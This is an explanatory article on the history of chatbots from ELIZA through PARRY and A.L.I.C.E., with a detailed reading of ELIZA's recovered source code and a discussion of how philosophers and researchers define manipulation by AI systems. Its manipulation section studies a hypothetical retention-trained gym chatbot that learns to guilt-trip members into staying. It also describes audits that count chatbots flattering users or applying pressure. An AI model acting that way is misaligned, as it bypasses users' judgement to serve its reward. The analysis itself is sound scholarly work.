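# From ELIZA to modern chatbots: why conversational programs seem to understand and how they can manipulate users

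## What chatbots are and what it means for one to manipulate

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Histories of the subject usually start with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the mid-1960s and described in a 1966 paper. ELIZA produces its replies by applying rules from a separate file, called the script, to each sentence the user types. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back.

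Nobody called ELIZA a chatbot at the time, because the word dates from the mid-1990s, as Shrager notes in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024). He argues that Weizenbaum never set out to build one, and that the program was a platform for research into how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types.

Some people who typed to ELIZA felt that it understood them. This reaction became known as the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. The effect is a form of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to things that are not human. Users can know that they are typing to software and still respond as if someone were listening. Shrager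 considers this normal, since people constantly assign meaning to what they read or hear and usually correct their mistakes when the mistakes matter.

The main dates in the history of chatbots are these:

- 1966: Weizenbaum publishes his description of ELIZA.
- 1972: The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby develops PARRY, which imitates a patient with paranoia.
- 1991: The Loebner Prize begins, a yearly contest in which judges try to tell programs from people.
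- 1995: Richard Wallace releases A.L.I.C.E., which other developers go on to adapt.
- 2000s: Bots spread through instant-messaging services and company websites; Alaska Airlines introduces "Ask Jenn" in 2008.
- 2011 to 2014: Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa make spoken assistants common.
- 2017: The company Luka launches Replika, a companion chatbot, meaning one offered as a friend, partner or confidant.
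- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Late 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their competitors have more than a billion users between them.

The chatbots at the end of that list run on large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to converse.

### Turing's imitation game

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation is older than any chatbot. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator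 is wrong as often as before.

Later in the same paper, Turing restated the game with a computer as A and a man as B. This version is closer to what people now call a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must say whether the partner is a person or a program. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He assumed these computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), some six thousand times what the Manchester computer of his day could hold.

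Turing offered the 70 per cent figure as a prediction and did not call it a pass mark. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so a program could fulfil the prediction by misleading judges in only three games out of ten, while they still did clearly better than chance. In his original question, Turing also set a different standard by comparing the machine's success with a man's at the same pretence.

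Turing conceded one strong objection to the game. A machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He answered that the objection does not matter if a machine does play well. The game is also relevant to manipulation because it measures deception. Player A succeeds by making the interrogator believe something false. But the interrogator has agreed to play and is on guard, unlike someone who opens a chat window to ask about a refund.

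### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose a woman goes to the front desk of her gym to cancel her membership, and the clerk wants her to stay. If he points out that she came twice a week all winter and that rejoining in the autumn will cost more than a three-month pause, he is persuading her, because he gives her reasons she can weigh. If he falsely tells her that the contract forbids cancelling before December, he is deceiving her. He might instead say that her trainer will take it very personally after putting in so many hours with her. Most people would call that manipulation, even though the trainer may well be hurt, because the remark works on her guilt and has little to do with whether the gym is worth the money.

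Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Experimenters tend to use the word for both fair and unfair means, while philosophers often reserve "rational persuasion" for giving reasons. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through hidden aims, false urgency or guilt. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people form judgements. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact but gives them only one acceptable option, as when a clerk threatens a customer with ruinous legal costs unless she stays.

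In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They note that a manipulator can use true statements just as well. For example, someone could keep a friend off a plane by mentioning some recent crashes. They also report broad agreement that a deceiver must intend to create a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. For programs, it is often more practical to ask only whether the user ended up with a false belief, and to consider intent separately.

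It is harder to say exactly what makes the clerk's remark about the trainer manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) roughly sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Taken literally, "bypassing reason" is too narrow. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but not nagging, flattery or emotional blackmail, which all leave the target able to think.

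Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more workable version, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both operate in the open. It also fits the worry about online services that learn a great deal about their users and use that knowledge covertly.

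Guilt trips are the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's case of a father who keeps telling his adult daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. Nothing about his method is hidden, yet it still looks like manipulation. Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation the moment the target sees through it. The wrong would then depend on the victim's alertness, which invites the conclusion that potential victims should simply pay more attention. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that the father's guilt trip isn't manipulation, because the daughter either could have resisted, in which case she was moved by bad reasons, or could not, in which case he coerced her. They can also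 fall back on a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Radim Belohrad, that the influence may be in plain view as long as the intention behind it is concealed. The gym member, for example, hears the remark about her trainer but may not realise that the clerk earns a bonus for every member who stays.

Carroll and colleagues study manipulation by computer systems. They set out four criteria that people have used to define manipulation and show the problems with each, but they do not offer a definition of their own.

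- Incentive: a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. More formally, there is a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
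- Harm: on one proposal, the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a program that produced text at random could produce a manipulative line by chance. Harm is a hard criterion to apply because people disagree about which changes of mind are harmful. The covertness criterion doesn't specify what the person must be unaware of, which could be the method, the training, or the fact that a program is involved.

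### Why intent is a hard criterion for a program

Intent is the hardest part of manipulation to define. Suppose the gym replaces its clerk with a chatbot, and its engineers adjust the chatbot after each conversation to produce more of whatever kept members from leaving. The chatbot soon starts telling members how hurt their trainers will be, though no one at the gym wrote that line or asked for it.

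Some formal definitions of intent might apply to chatbots. One, from the researcher Henry Ashton and described by Carroll and colleagues, counts a result as intended if the system had alternatives, could observe when the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to check because an investigator needs access to the system's model of the world, and in a language model any such model is implicit and hard to extract. An investigator can instead change the consequences of what the chatbot says and see how it responds. If it drops the remark about the trainer as soon as the remark stops working, and finds another that does work, its behaviour looks like the product of planning. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it to require. But if the definition of manipulation doesn't require intent,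 it would include a single harmful reply that a system produced while trying things at random.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several other places to look for intent: the designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions, and the system's foreseeable effects. Considering foreseeable effects brings the inquiry closer to negligence. Statutes set their own criteria. For the gym, foreseeable effects are probably the best fit, because anyone who rewards a program only for retention should expect this kind of behavior.

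Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, does not require an intention to trick. He gives the example of website software that tests several designs on visitors and automatically adopts the most successful one. That design may turn out to be a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users towards what serves the provider rather than themselves. The site's owner wanted sales and never looked at how the design produced them. Klenk's criterion is indifference. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the choice of method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. By this criterion, the gym's chatbot is manipulative, and so are fraudsters and many parents of small children. Klenk accepts the result about parents because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

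DOCTOR is a good test of these accounts because it works so simply. Users may not know where its replies come from, and Weizenbaum chose the setting with that in mind. In a passage that Shrager quotes, he wrote that one party in a psychiatric interview can pose as "knowing almost nothing of the real world" without spoiling the conversation. But he explained how the program worked in the same paper, expressly to dispel its magic, and the script doesn't steer users towards any particular decision. DOCTOR therefore doesn't qualify as hidden influence unless someone exploits it, for example to collect secrets from people who believe they are talking to a doctor.

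ELIZA does little better on the four criteria. It undergoes no training and receives no reward, so it has no incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Its fixed rules assign no meaning to the conversation, so it has nothing that could constitute intent. It may be covert, and it could cause harm if someone in distress relies on its replies. It comes closest to meeting the criterion of indifference, because Weizenbaum wanted replies that would sustain a conversation, whether or not they showed the user any reason to continue it. If keeping the user typing counts as an effect he aimed at, DOCTOR is mildly manipulative in Klenk's sense, though this may equally mean that the criterion is too broad.

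### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single measurement can establish whether a chatbot manipulates people, so answering that question requires several kinds of evidence about different parts of it.

Source code is the most exact kind of evidence about a chatbot. ELIZA's program and script determine how it turns a user's sentence into a reply, so reading them can show whether it understood anything. The code does not record how users felt. Large language models have no comparable text to read, because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Carroll and colleagues warn that even the stated training objective does not reveal all of a model's incentives, because a model that learns from internet text can pick up manipulative habits from it.

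Testimony fills part of the gap. An eyewitness can establish that a reaction occurred at least once and what it looked like, but not how common it was. Witnesses also often tell their stories years later and to make a point.

Imitation tests produce a pass rate, the share of conversations in which judges took the program for the human. That rate applies only to the judges, conversation length and instructions used in the test. Weizenbaum asked early on what role the initial instruction to the subject plays, in a passage that Shrager reproduces. A high pass rate shows that a program can deceive people about what it is, but leaves open whether it understands anything or could persuade anyone to do anything.

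To show that a chatbot changed someone's mind, researchers need a comparison, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Randomised experiments provide one by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. These experiments usually measure persuasion in the broad sense. To call a shift in opinion manipulation, somebody still has to examine how the chatbot influenced the person. Asking participants whether they noticed being influenced is unreliable because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the question itself can prompt a yes. Most experiments are also short, and the participants know that they are in a study.

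Audits examine the means of manipulation directly. Researchers feed a chatbot prepared inputs, or sample its conversations, and count how often it flatters, makes things up or applies pressure. This shows what users are exposed to, but not how it affects them. Classifying the replies also takes judgement. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent exchange.

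Records of use, such as surveys and conversation logs, cover ordinary life on a scale no laboratory can match. They can show who uses chatbots, for how long and for what, but they are poor evidence of causes. If heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people, the chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have sought out the chatbots. Researchers also have trouble getting the fullest logs, because the companies hold them and have little reason to help anyone publish a damaging result.

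Individual cases contain details that are lost in averages. A lawsuit or medical report can reveal months of messages between one person and one chatbot, and show that a particular course of events is possible. But a court complaint is one side's account, and even a complete transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

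## What the recovered source code shows about ELIZA

ELIZA rearranges the words of a sentence without keeping any record of what they mean. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared the method to a foreigner with a good ear and very little English, who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and catches only the first two words. He wants to seem sympathetic, so he replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He can do this without knowing what "unhappy" means, because he only needs a template that recognises "I am" and a stock phrase to put in front of whatever comes next.

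ELIZA's templates and stock phrases are in the script, so Weizenbaum could change the style or language of the conversation by loading a different script. By 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. He printed the DOCTOR script as an appendix to his paper but left out the program itself, so for more than fifty years anyone who wanted to know how ELIZA worked had to rely on his description.

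### How ELIZA turns a sentence into a reply

A user typed a remark on a typewriter connected to a shared computer and pressed the carriage return twice. Users had to do without question marks, because the system treated a question mark as an instruction to delete the line. ELIZA then worked through these steps:

1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50.
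2. During the same pass it swaps pronouns. "I" and "me" become "you", "my" becomes "your", and "you" becomes "I".
3. It cuts the text at commas and full stops. If it has already found a keyword, it throws away everything after the mark. If it hasn't, it throws away everything before the mark and reads on.
4. It puts the keywords it finds on a list called the keystack. Each keyword has a rank, which is 0 unless the script gives a higher one. A keyword that outranks all the earlier ones goes on top, and any other goes to the bottom.
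5. It takes the keyword on top and tries that keyword's decomposition rules in order until one fits. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits the sentence into numbered parts. In these patterns a 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and any other number stands for exactly that many words.
6. It builds the reply with a reassembly rule, a template in which a number stands for one of the parts. Each decomposition rule has its own list of these templates. ELIZA uses the next one on the list each time the pattern fits, and goes back to the first after it has used them all.
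7. If the sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA either brings back something the user said earlier or prints a remark that would suit almost any conversation, such as PLEASE GO ON.

Weizenbaum demonstrates decomposition and reassembly with the sentence "It seems that you hate me" and the rule (0 YOU 0 ME). The rule fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me", and it splits this one into four parts:

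| Part | Element of the rule | Words in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | it seems that |
| 2 | YOU | you |
| 3 | 0 | hate |
| 4 | ME | me |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). ELIZA drops part 1, replaces the number 3 with part 3, and prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The rule (0 YOU 1 ME) would have worked here too, but it would fail on "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me".

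This demonstration leaves out the pronoun swap. Under the DOCTOR script, ELIZA changes the sentence to "it seems that I hate you" before it tries any rule. The keyword is still "you", and the first two patterns on its list, (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0) and (0 I ARE 0), do not fit the sentence, but the third, (0 I 0 YOU), does. That pattern has seven reassembly rules, and the first produces WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The reply in Weizenbaum's demonstration comes from the third rule, so a user would not see it until the third time a sentence fitted the pattern.

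The odd grammar of (0 I ARE 0) is deliberate. Swapping pronouns word by word turns "You are very helpful" into "I are very helpful", so Weizenbaum wrote a pattern that matches the mistake and paired it with the template WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4, which corrects it.

His second example, "I know everybody laughed at me", shows why keywords need ranks. Both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If they had the same rank, ELIZA would use "I" because it comes first. None of the specific patterns for "I" fits this sentence, so ELIZA would reach the last pattern, (0), which matches anything and treats the whole text as part 1. The first template for that pattern is (YOU SAY 1), so the reply would be YOU SAY YOU KNOW EVERYBODY LAUGHED AT YOU.

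Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to do better than echo the user. He thought that people who say "everybody", "always" or "nobody" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so the DOCTOR script gives "everybody" a rank of 2 and "I" no rank, which counts as 0. Given "I know everybody laughed at me", ELIZA changes "I" to "you" and puts the keyword on the empty keystack. It skips "know" and puts "everybody" on top of the keystack because of its higher rank. It then skips "laughed" and "at" and changes "me" to "you", which adds nothing to the keystack in this script. The text is now "you know everybody laughed at you". The pattern for "everybody" splits it into "you know", "everybody" and "laughed at you", and the first template, (REALLY, 2), inserts the second part to produce REALLY, EVERYBODY. The next time the pattern matches, ELIZA replies SURELY NOT EVERYBODY, and the time after that, CAN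 YOU THINK OF ANYONE IN PARTICULAR.

A user might find that last question perceptive, and in a sense it is. Weizenbaum pointed out that rules of this kind rest on quite specific hypotheses about the world, so the script does contain some knowledge. But that knowledge came from Weizenbaum when he wrote the rule. ELIZA applies the rule without judging whether it suits the sentence, and would apply it equally to "Everybody enjoyed the picnic".

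ELIZA uses keywords lower on the keystack when the top one doesn't fit the sentence. "Like" has a rank of 10 because it signals a comparison in sentences such as "You are like my father in some ways", and DOCTOR can ask WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE. "I like cake" makes no comparison, and the pattern for comparisons fails because it requires "am", "is", "are" or "was" before "like". The next rule contains the instruction NEWKEY, which makes ELIZA discard "like" and try the next keyword on the stack, "I". The reply is YOU SAY YOU LIKE CAKE.

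The rules produce nonsense when a sentence has the expected words in an unexpected construction. For the keyword "your", which becomes "my" in the swap, DOCTOR has the pattern (0 MY 0) and templates such as (WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN 3). If a user types "She admired your garden", part 3 is "garden" and the reply makes sense. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, typed "your spoon is too big" into a restored copy of the original program. Part 3 was "spoon is too big", and ELIZA printed WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. When they repeated the sentence, it used the next template and printed ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG. The program has no grammar for checking its output, so it can't detect these errors.

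ELIZA's most impressive trick is bringing up something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a remark, ELIZA answers as usual but also makes a second reply from the remark and stores it for later. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Twelve remarks later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this is connected with "THE FACT THAT YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". "Bullies" is not a keyword, so the program prints the oldest reply in its store. It would do the same for any other remark without a keyword, although the reply reads as if a listener had connected the two remarks.

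### Finding the program and running it again

Programmers wrote their own versions of ELIZA from the published description, mostly in Lisp and BASIC, and many people came to believe that the original was in Lisp too. The original code was found in 2021. Marino and Berry (2024) recount in *Reading ELIZA* that a research librarian had given Marino a lead on a box among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT, and that Berry told Shrager the code might be in that archive. Because of the Covid pandemic, Shrager searched by video call while the archivist Myles Crowley opened the boxes. The first folder they tried, in a box of "computer conversations", held a fan-fold printout of ELIZA with a DOCTOR script attached. Weizenbaum's estate agreed to put the code in the public domain.

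ELIZA is written in MAD-SLIP, which combines MAD, a general-purpose programming language of the time, with SLIP, a set of list-handling routines that Weizenbaum had written before he came to MIT. Estimates of the program's length differ because they include different parts of the code. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, puts the main program at around 230 lines, while Marino and Berry give 411 for ELIZA as a whole. Lane and colleagues count about 2,600, including the supporting code ELIZA needs to run. Hardly any of the code has comments.

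The printout was not quite complete enough to run, although MIT's catalogue entry for Weizenbaum's *Computer conversations, 1965* describes it as a complete listing. Lane and colleagues wanted to run ELIZA on its original set-up, an IBM 7094 computer with MIT's early time-sharing system CTSS, which let about thirty people use the machine at once. Another enthusiast, David Pitts, had already written software that imitates the 7094 and had got CTSS working on it. Text-recognition software worked poorly on the faded print and cryptic abbreviations, so two members of the team typed in most of the code by hand.

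The team then found that several functions were missing. They replaced one with a routine from the CTSS library and wrote two others themselves. They couldn't find one of these two, called LETTER, in any manual, but they worked out from the code that called it that it must sort characters into 14 categories. On its first run, the program read its script, accepted the line "Men are all alike", and crashed because of a single missing character in the supporting code. On 21 December 2024, ELIZA answered the same line with IN WHAT WAY. The team estimates that 96 per cent of the running code is exactly what they found in the archive.

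Running the program also exposed a bug that would have been very hard to find by reading the code. If a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", this version of ELIZA crashes because SLIP treats the number as a memory address and tries to read from it. The team left the bug in because they wanted people to be able to use the program as it had been.

To test whether the recovered program was the ELIZA of the 1966 paper, researchers loaded the published DOCTOR script, with its misprints corrected, and typed in the user's half of the published conversation. The replies matched except in two places. "He says I'm depressed much of the time" produced gibberish until they changed "I'm" to "I am", and "You are like my father in some ways" got the reply "= DIT", which is part of the script's notation. Both failures occurred because the recovered program lacks features that Weizenbaum describes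 in the paper. One is an instruction called PRE, which rewrites part of a sentence before passing it to another keyword's rules. The other allows templates from another keyword's list to be used partway through a keyword's own list. The keystack and NEWKEY are also missing, so this version could not have handled "I like cake" properly.

Anthony Hay, a programmer who worked on the restoration, dates the code to March 1965. Hay (2024) notes that Weizenbaum submitted his paper that September and must have added the missing features in between. The restored program is therefore an earlier version of the ELIZA that the paper describes, and the code for the later version is still missing.

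### What the paper left out

The 1966 paper mentions that ELIZA cuts sentences at commas and full stops, but the code also cuts them at the word "but". In the published conversation, the user types "You are not very aggressive but I think", with no comma before "but", and ends the sentence by saying that ELIZA doesn't want her to notice. ELIZA replies WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE. If it hadn't cut the sentence at "but", the reply would have included the second half with its pronouns swapped, ending BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT. Marino and Berry report that the team could reproduce the conversation only by treating "but" as a stop. The omission is small, but it makes the program look cleverer than it is, because a reader who follows the paper's rules can't work out how ELIZA picked the right half of the sentence.

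The paper is also vague about memory. Weizenbaum writes only that ELIZA brings back a stored remark when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state. Shrager's 2021 page shows that in the code this mechanism is a variable called LIMIT, which repeatedly counts from 1 to 4. When a user's remark contains no keyword, ELIZA prints the oldest stored reply if there is one and LIMIT is at 4; otherwise it prints a stock remark. So the timing of the question about the boyfriend, which does much to make ELIZA seem a thoughtful listener, came from a counter that runs regardless of what the user types.

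According to Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, ELIZA's code stores a remark using one of four templates, which it chooses by calculating a number from the remark's last word. Weizenbaum writes in his paper that this choice is random. Since nothing else in the published procedure is random, the same remarks typed in the same order will always get the same replies.

Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that the question about the boyfriend uses the last of the four memory templates, when he expected the first. He took this as evidence that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to make the conversation more impressive. Hay replied, on Shrager's website ELIZAGEN, that a random choice could easily have landed on the last one. In the code, the choice depends on the word "here" at the end of the boyfriend remark, rather than on luck. The restored program departed from the published conversation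 in two places, and this question was not one of them. Weizenbaum did edit drafts of the transcript by hand, but his program really does give this reply.

The recovered code also lets users teach ELIZA during a conversation. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, and wrote that a "teacher" could keep improving its language, but he said little about how. In the recovered version, a user who types a plus sign gets the reply PLEASE INSTRUCT ME. The user can then display the rules for a keyword, add or replace templates, change the keyword's rank, and return to the conversation to test the changes. Lane and colleagues used this mode to teach ELIZA to answer "hi". Their first attempt failed on "hi to all my friends" because "my" outranked "hi", so they gave "hi" a rank of 9. Weizenbaum seems to have dropped the teaching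 mode soon afterwards. The 1966 paper describes a different method, in which the user types EDIT and changes the script in a text editor.

### Was ELIZA a platform?

Eight of the people who recovered the code used it in *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026) to argue that ELIZA was a far more sophisticated system than earlier accounts suggest. In a summary of the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was a general platform for conversational programs and that DOCTOR, the therapist, was one demonstration of it. They say sixty years of copies obscured this distinction because the programmers who wrote them treated DOCTOR as the whole system.

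They count at least five major versions. The table follows the descriptions that Berry (2024) gives of each.

| Version | What distinguishes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1965a | Cuts sentences only at commas and full stops | Flowcharts in the MIT archive |
| 1965b | Also cuts at "but"; has the teaching mode; lacks NEWKEY | The recovered program |
| 1966 | Adds the keystack and NEWKEY | Weizenbaum's paper and the published DOCTOR script |
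| 1967 | Can carry out calculations and hold three scripts at once | A second paper by Weizenbaum; several surviving scripts |
| 1968 and later | More elaborate programming within scripts | A published plan; traces of later scripts |

The 1967 version differed most from its predecessors. Weizenbaum gave it an evaluator, which could carry out instructions written in a script and store the results. It could also fetch new scripts from a disk and pass information between them. One surviving script, ARITHM, does arithmetic during a conversation. Others taught physics or talked about the states of New England. The script SPACKS, which discussed a line by the poet Barry Spacks, is lost, but printed output from it survives. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used a script called YAPYAP for psychiatric research. Steve Ward, an MIT undergraduate, wrote one that parodied Richard Nixon's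 speech. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the later system in their courses, and a manual for scriptwriters survives from 1968. But nobody has found the source code of any version after 1965, and for more than a dozen scripts only the names remain.

The first part of the argument is plainly right. Weizenbaum separated the program from its scripts from the beginning, and in the 1966 paper he warned that the therapist example might "run away with what it is supposed to illustrate". The teaching mode is further evidence, since a program meant only to play a therapist has little use for it. An outline in Weizenbaum's archive, which was to accompany the 1966 paper according to ELIZAGEN, also supports the argument because it proposes experiments on misunderstanding in conversation and uses in education. These finds seem to strengthen Shrager's earlier case that ELIZA was a research tool.

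The claim of sophistication holds up well for the later system but less well for the one that became famous. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that the only serious scripts in existence imitated psychotherapists. A year later, in a passage Berry quotes, he said the original system "can do very little other than generate plausible responses". Even Hay, one of the book's authors, calls ELIZA "quite a simple program". When he compared the published DOCTOR script with the two earlier drafts in the archive, he saw that it had grown piecemeal. Between the drafts, for example, the replies for the keyword "what" increased from three to nine. He writes that the changes made ELIZA better at hiding its lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan".

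The number of versions is also somewhat uncertain. On Berry's evidence, the second differs from the first by one extra stopping word and perhaps the teaching mode, which many programmers would call a revision rather than a new version. Part of the evidence for the last version describes work that was still being planned. From Shrager's description, YAPYAP appears to have been only slightly modified, presumably from DOCTOR, so it is weak evidence of ELIZA's range. These doubts don't affect the case for the 1967 system, which rests on Weizenbaum's own account and on scripts that do things DOCTOR cannot.

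Weizenbaum's 1966 paper reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, even though they were using the script published there, which relied on keywords, templates and a counter. The later version's ability to calculate and switch between scripts therefore cannot explain their reaction. Weizenbaum proposed testing understanding more strictly, by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears rather than just keep up a conversation. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded everything the user typed except the few remarks it stored under "my". He wrote that one of its principal objectives so far had been the "concealment of its lack of understanding", and that a more useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them.

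## How later chatbots produced their replies

The first programs to follow ELIZA were copies of it. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), near MIT, read Weizenbaum's paper when it came out and bet that he could write something similar. He also wanted an excuse to learn the programming language Lisp. BBN later helped build the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's version spread over it along with the firm's Lisp system. According to Shrager, it soon displaced the original, which nobody could reach over the ARPAnet. Cosell worked from the published paper and script, so he could copy the therapist but not the parts Weizenbaum had left out, such as the teaching mode.

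In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a BASIC version of ELIZA only a couple of pages long. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all appeared that year, and most home computers ran BASIC. Hobbyists typed in the program and altered it. Shrager, who wrote a BASIC ELIZA himself, thinks ELIZA may be the most copied program in history. The copies reached far more people, but they still produced their replies from keywords and templates.

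### PARRY and its moods

Kenneth Colby built PARRY at Stanford to test a theory of paranoia. In *Artificial Paranoia* (1971), Colby, Weber and Hilf make the patient PARRY imitates a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who bets on horses. He has attacked a bookmaker who he says did not pay him, and he now fears that the bookmaker's underworld friends will have him killed.

PARRY keeps three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. When the interviewer types something threatening or insulting, the program raises fear or anger by this formula:

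new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

The rise is a fraction that depends on the remark. An insult with a rise of 0.3 takes anger from 0 to 6, but only from 10 to 13. After each exchange, anger falls by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. Any increase in fear or anger also raises both mistrust and the minimum to which it can fall, so an interviewer who provokes PARRY cannot fully undo the increase in mistrust. Colby and colleagues admit they chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

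If the interviewer types "You need treatment", PARRY finds "you" within three words of a term on its abnormality list and classes the remark as a claim that the patient is mentally ill. Its anger level rises more than it would for a question such as "Do you think you might be paranoid?" The program then picks a reply from a list reserved for this situation. Colby's draft chapter *The Central Processes of the Model* (1973) gives the example I THINK I KNOW WHAT YOU DOCTORS ARE UP TO.

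The insult can also change PARRY's answer to the next question, even a harmless one. Before PARRY answers an ordinary question, it checks its fear level and then its anger level. If fear is high, it answers with something like WHY DO YOU WANT TO KNOW, and if fear is extreme, it ends the interview. If anger is high and fear is not, it ignores the question and attacks the interviewer. In one published interview, PARRY tells a story about the Mafia and the interviewer asks, "Are you sure of all this?" PARRY's fear and anger rise, and it replies YOU DON'T BELIEVE ME. The interviewer types that he is doing his best, and PARRY responds with silence.

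Mistrust also affects how PARRY classifies words. A compliment normally calms PARRY but raises its anger when mistrust is high. The word "bug" might mean an insect or a hidden microphone, and PARRY takes it as a reference to spying only when mistrust is above a certain level. ELIZA's counters and stored remarks can change which reply it gives, but they don't represent a mood.

Colby's team, however, wrote almost all of PARRY's sentences in advance and sorted them into lists. The program crosses each sentence off after using it. When a list runs out, PARRY outputs a request to change the subject, and when it has no more of these requests left, it ends the conversation. It can interpret little of what people type, but the character hides this. If it doesn't recognise a remark while it is telling one of its stories, it gives the next line of the story, which makes it look like a patient who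 can't let go of his obsession. Colby and colleagues acknowledge that this suits a program that relies on keywords.

Colby wanted to build a program, PARRY, that psychiatrists could not tell from a patient. The draft chapter *Validation* (1974) describes his test, in which eight psychiatrists conducted interviews and 33 rated transcripts. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975) reports thousands of interviews with the program over the ARPAnet.

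Other programmers chose characters who could be excused for knowing very little. Thomas Whalen wrote his entry for the 1995 Loebner Prize as a university cleaner who read no books or newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner was afraid of losing his job over a stolen radio, and Whalen hoped the judges would ask about that. Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, found the program convincing about the radio but hopeless on most other subjects. The 1995 winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, seemed to him little more than an ELIZA derivative. It often ended its replies with questions such as "How does that make you feel?", whether or not they fitted.

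### A.L.I.C.E. and its forty thousand rules

Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E. uses ELIZA's method on a much larger scale. Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, counts about 41,000 rules, against roughly 200 for ELIZA. He wrote them in AIML, a markup language that he and his collaborators designed for the purpose. Each rule, or "category", has a pattern to match against the user's words and a template for the reply. One rule, which he adapted from ELIZA, applies when the user types only the word "mother", and its reply is "Tell me more about your family." A second rule deals with longer sentences:

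```
<category>
<pattern>_ MOTHER</pattern>
<template><srai>MOTHER</srai></template>
</category>
```

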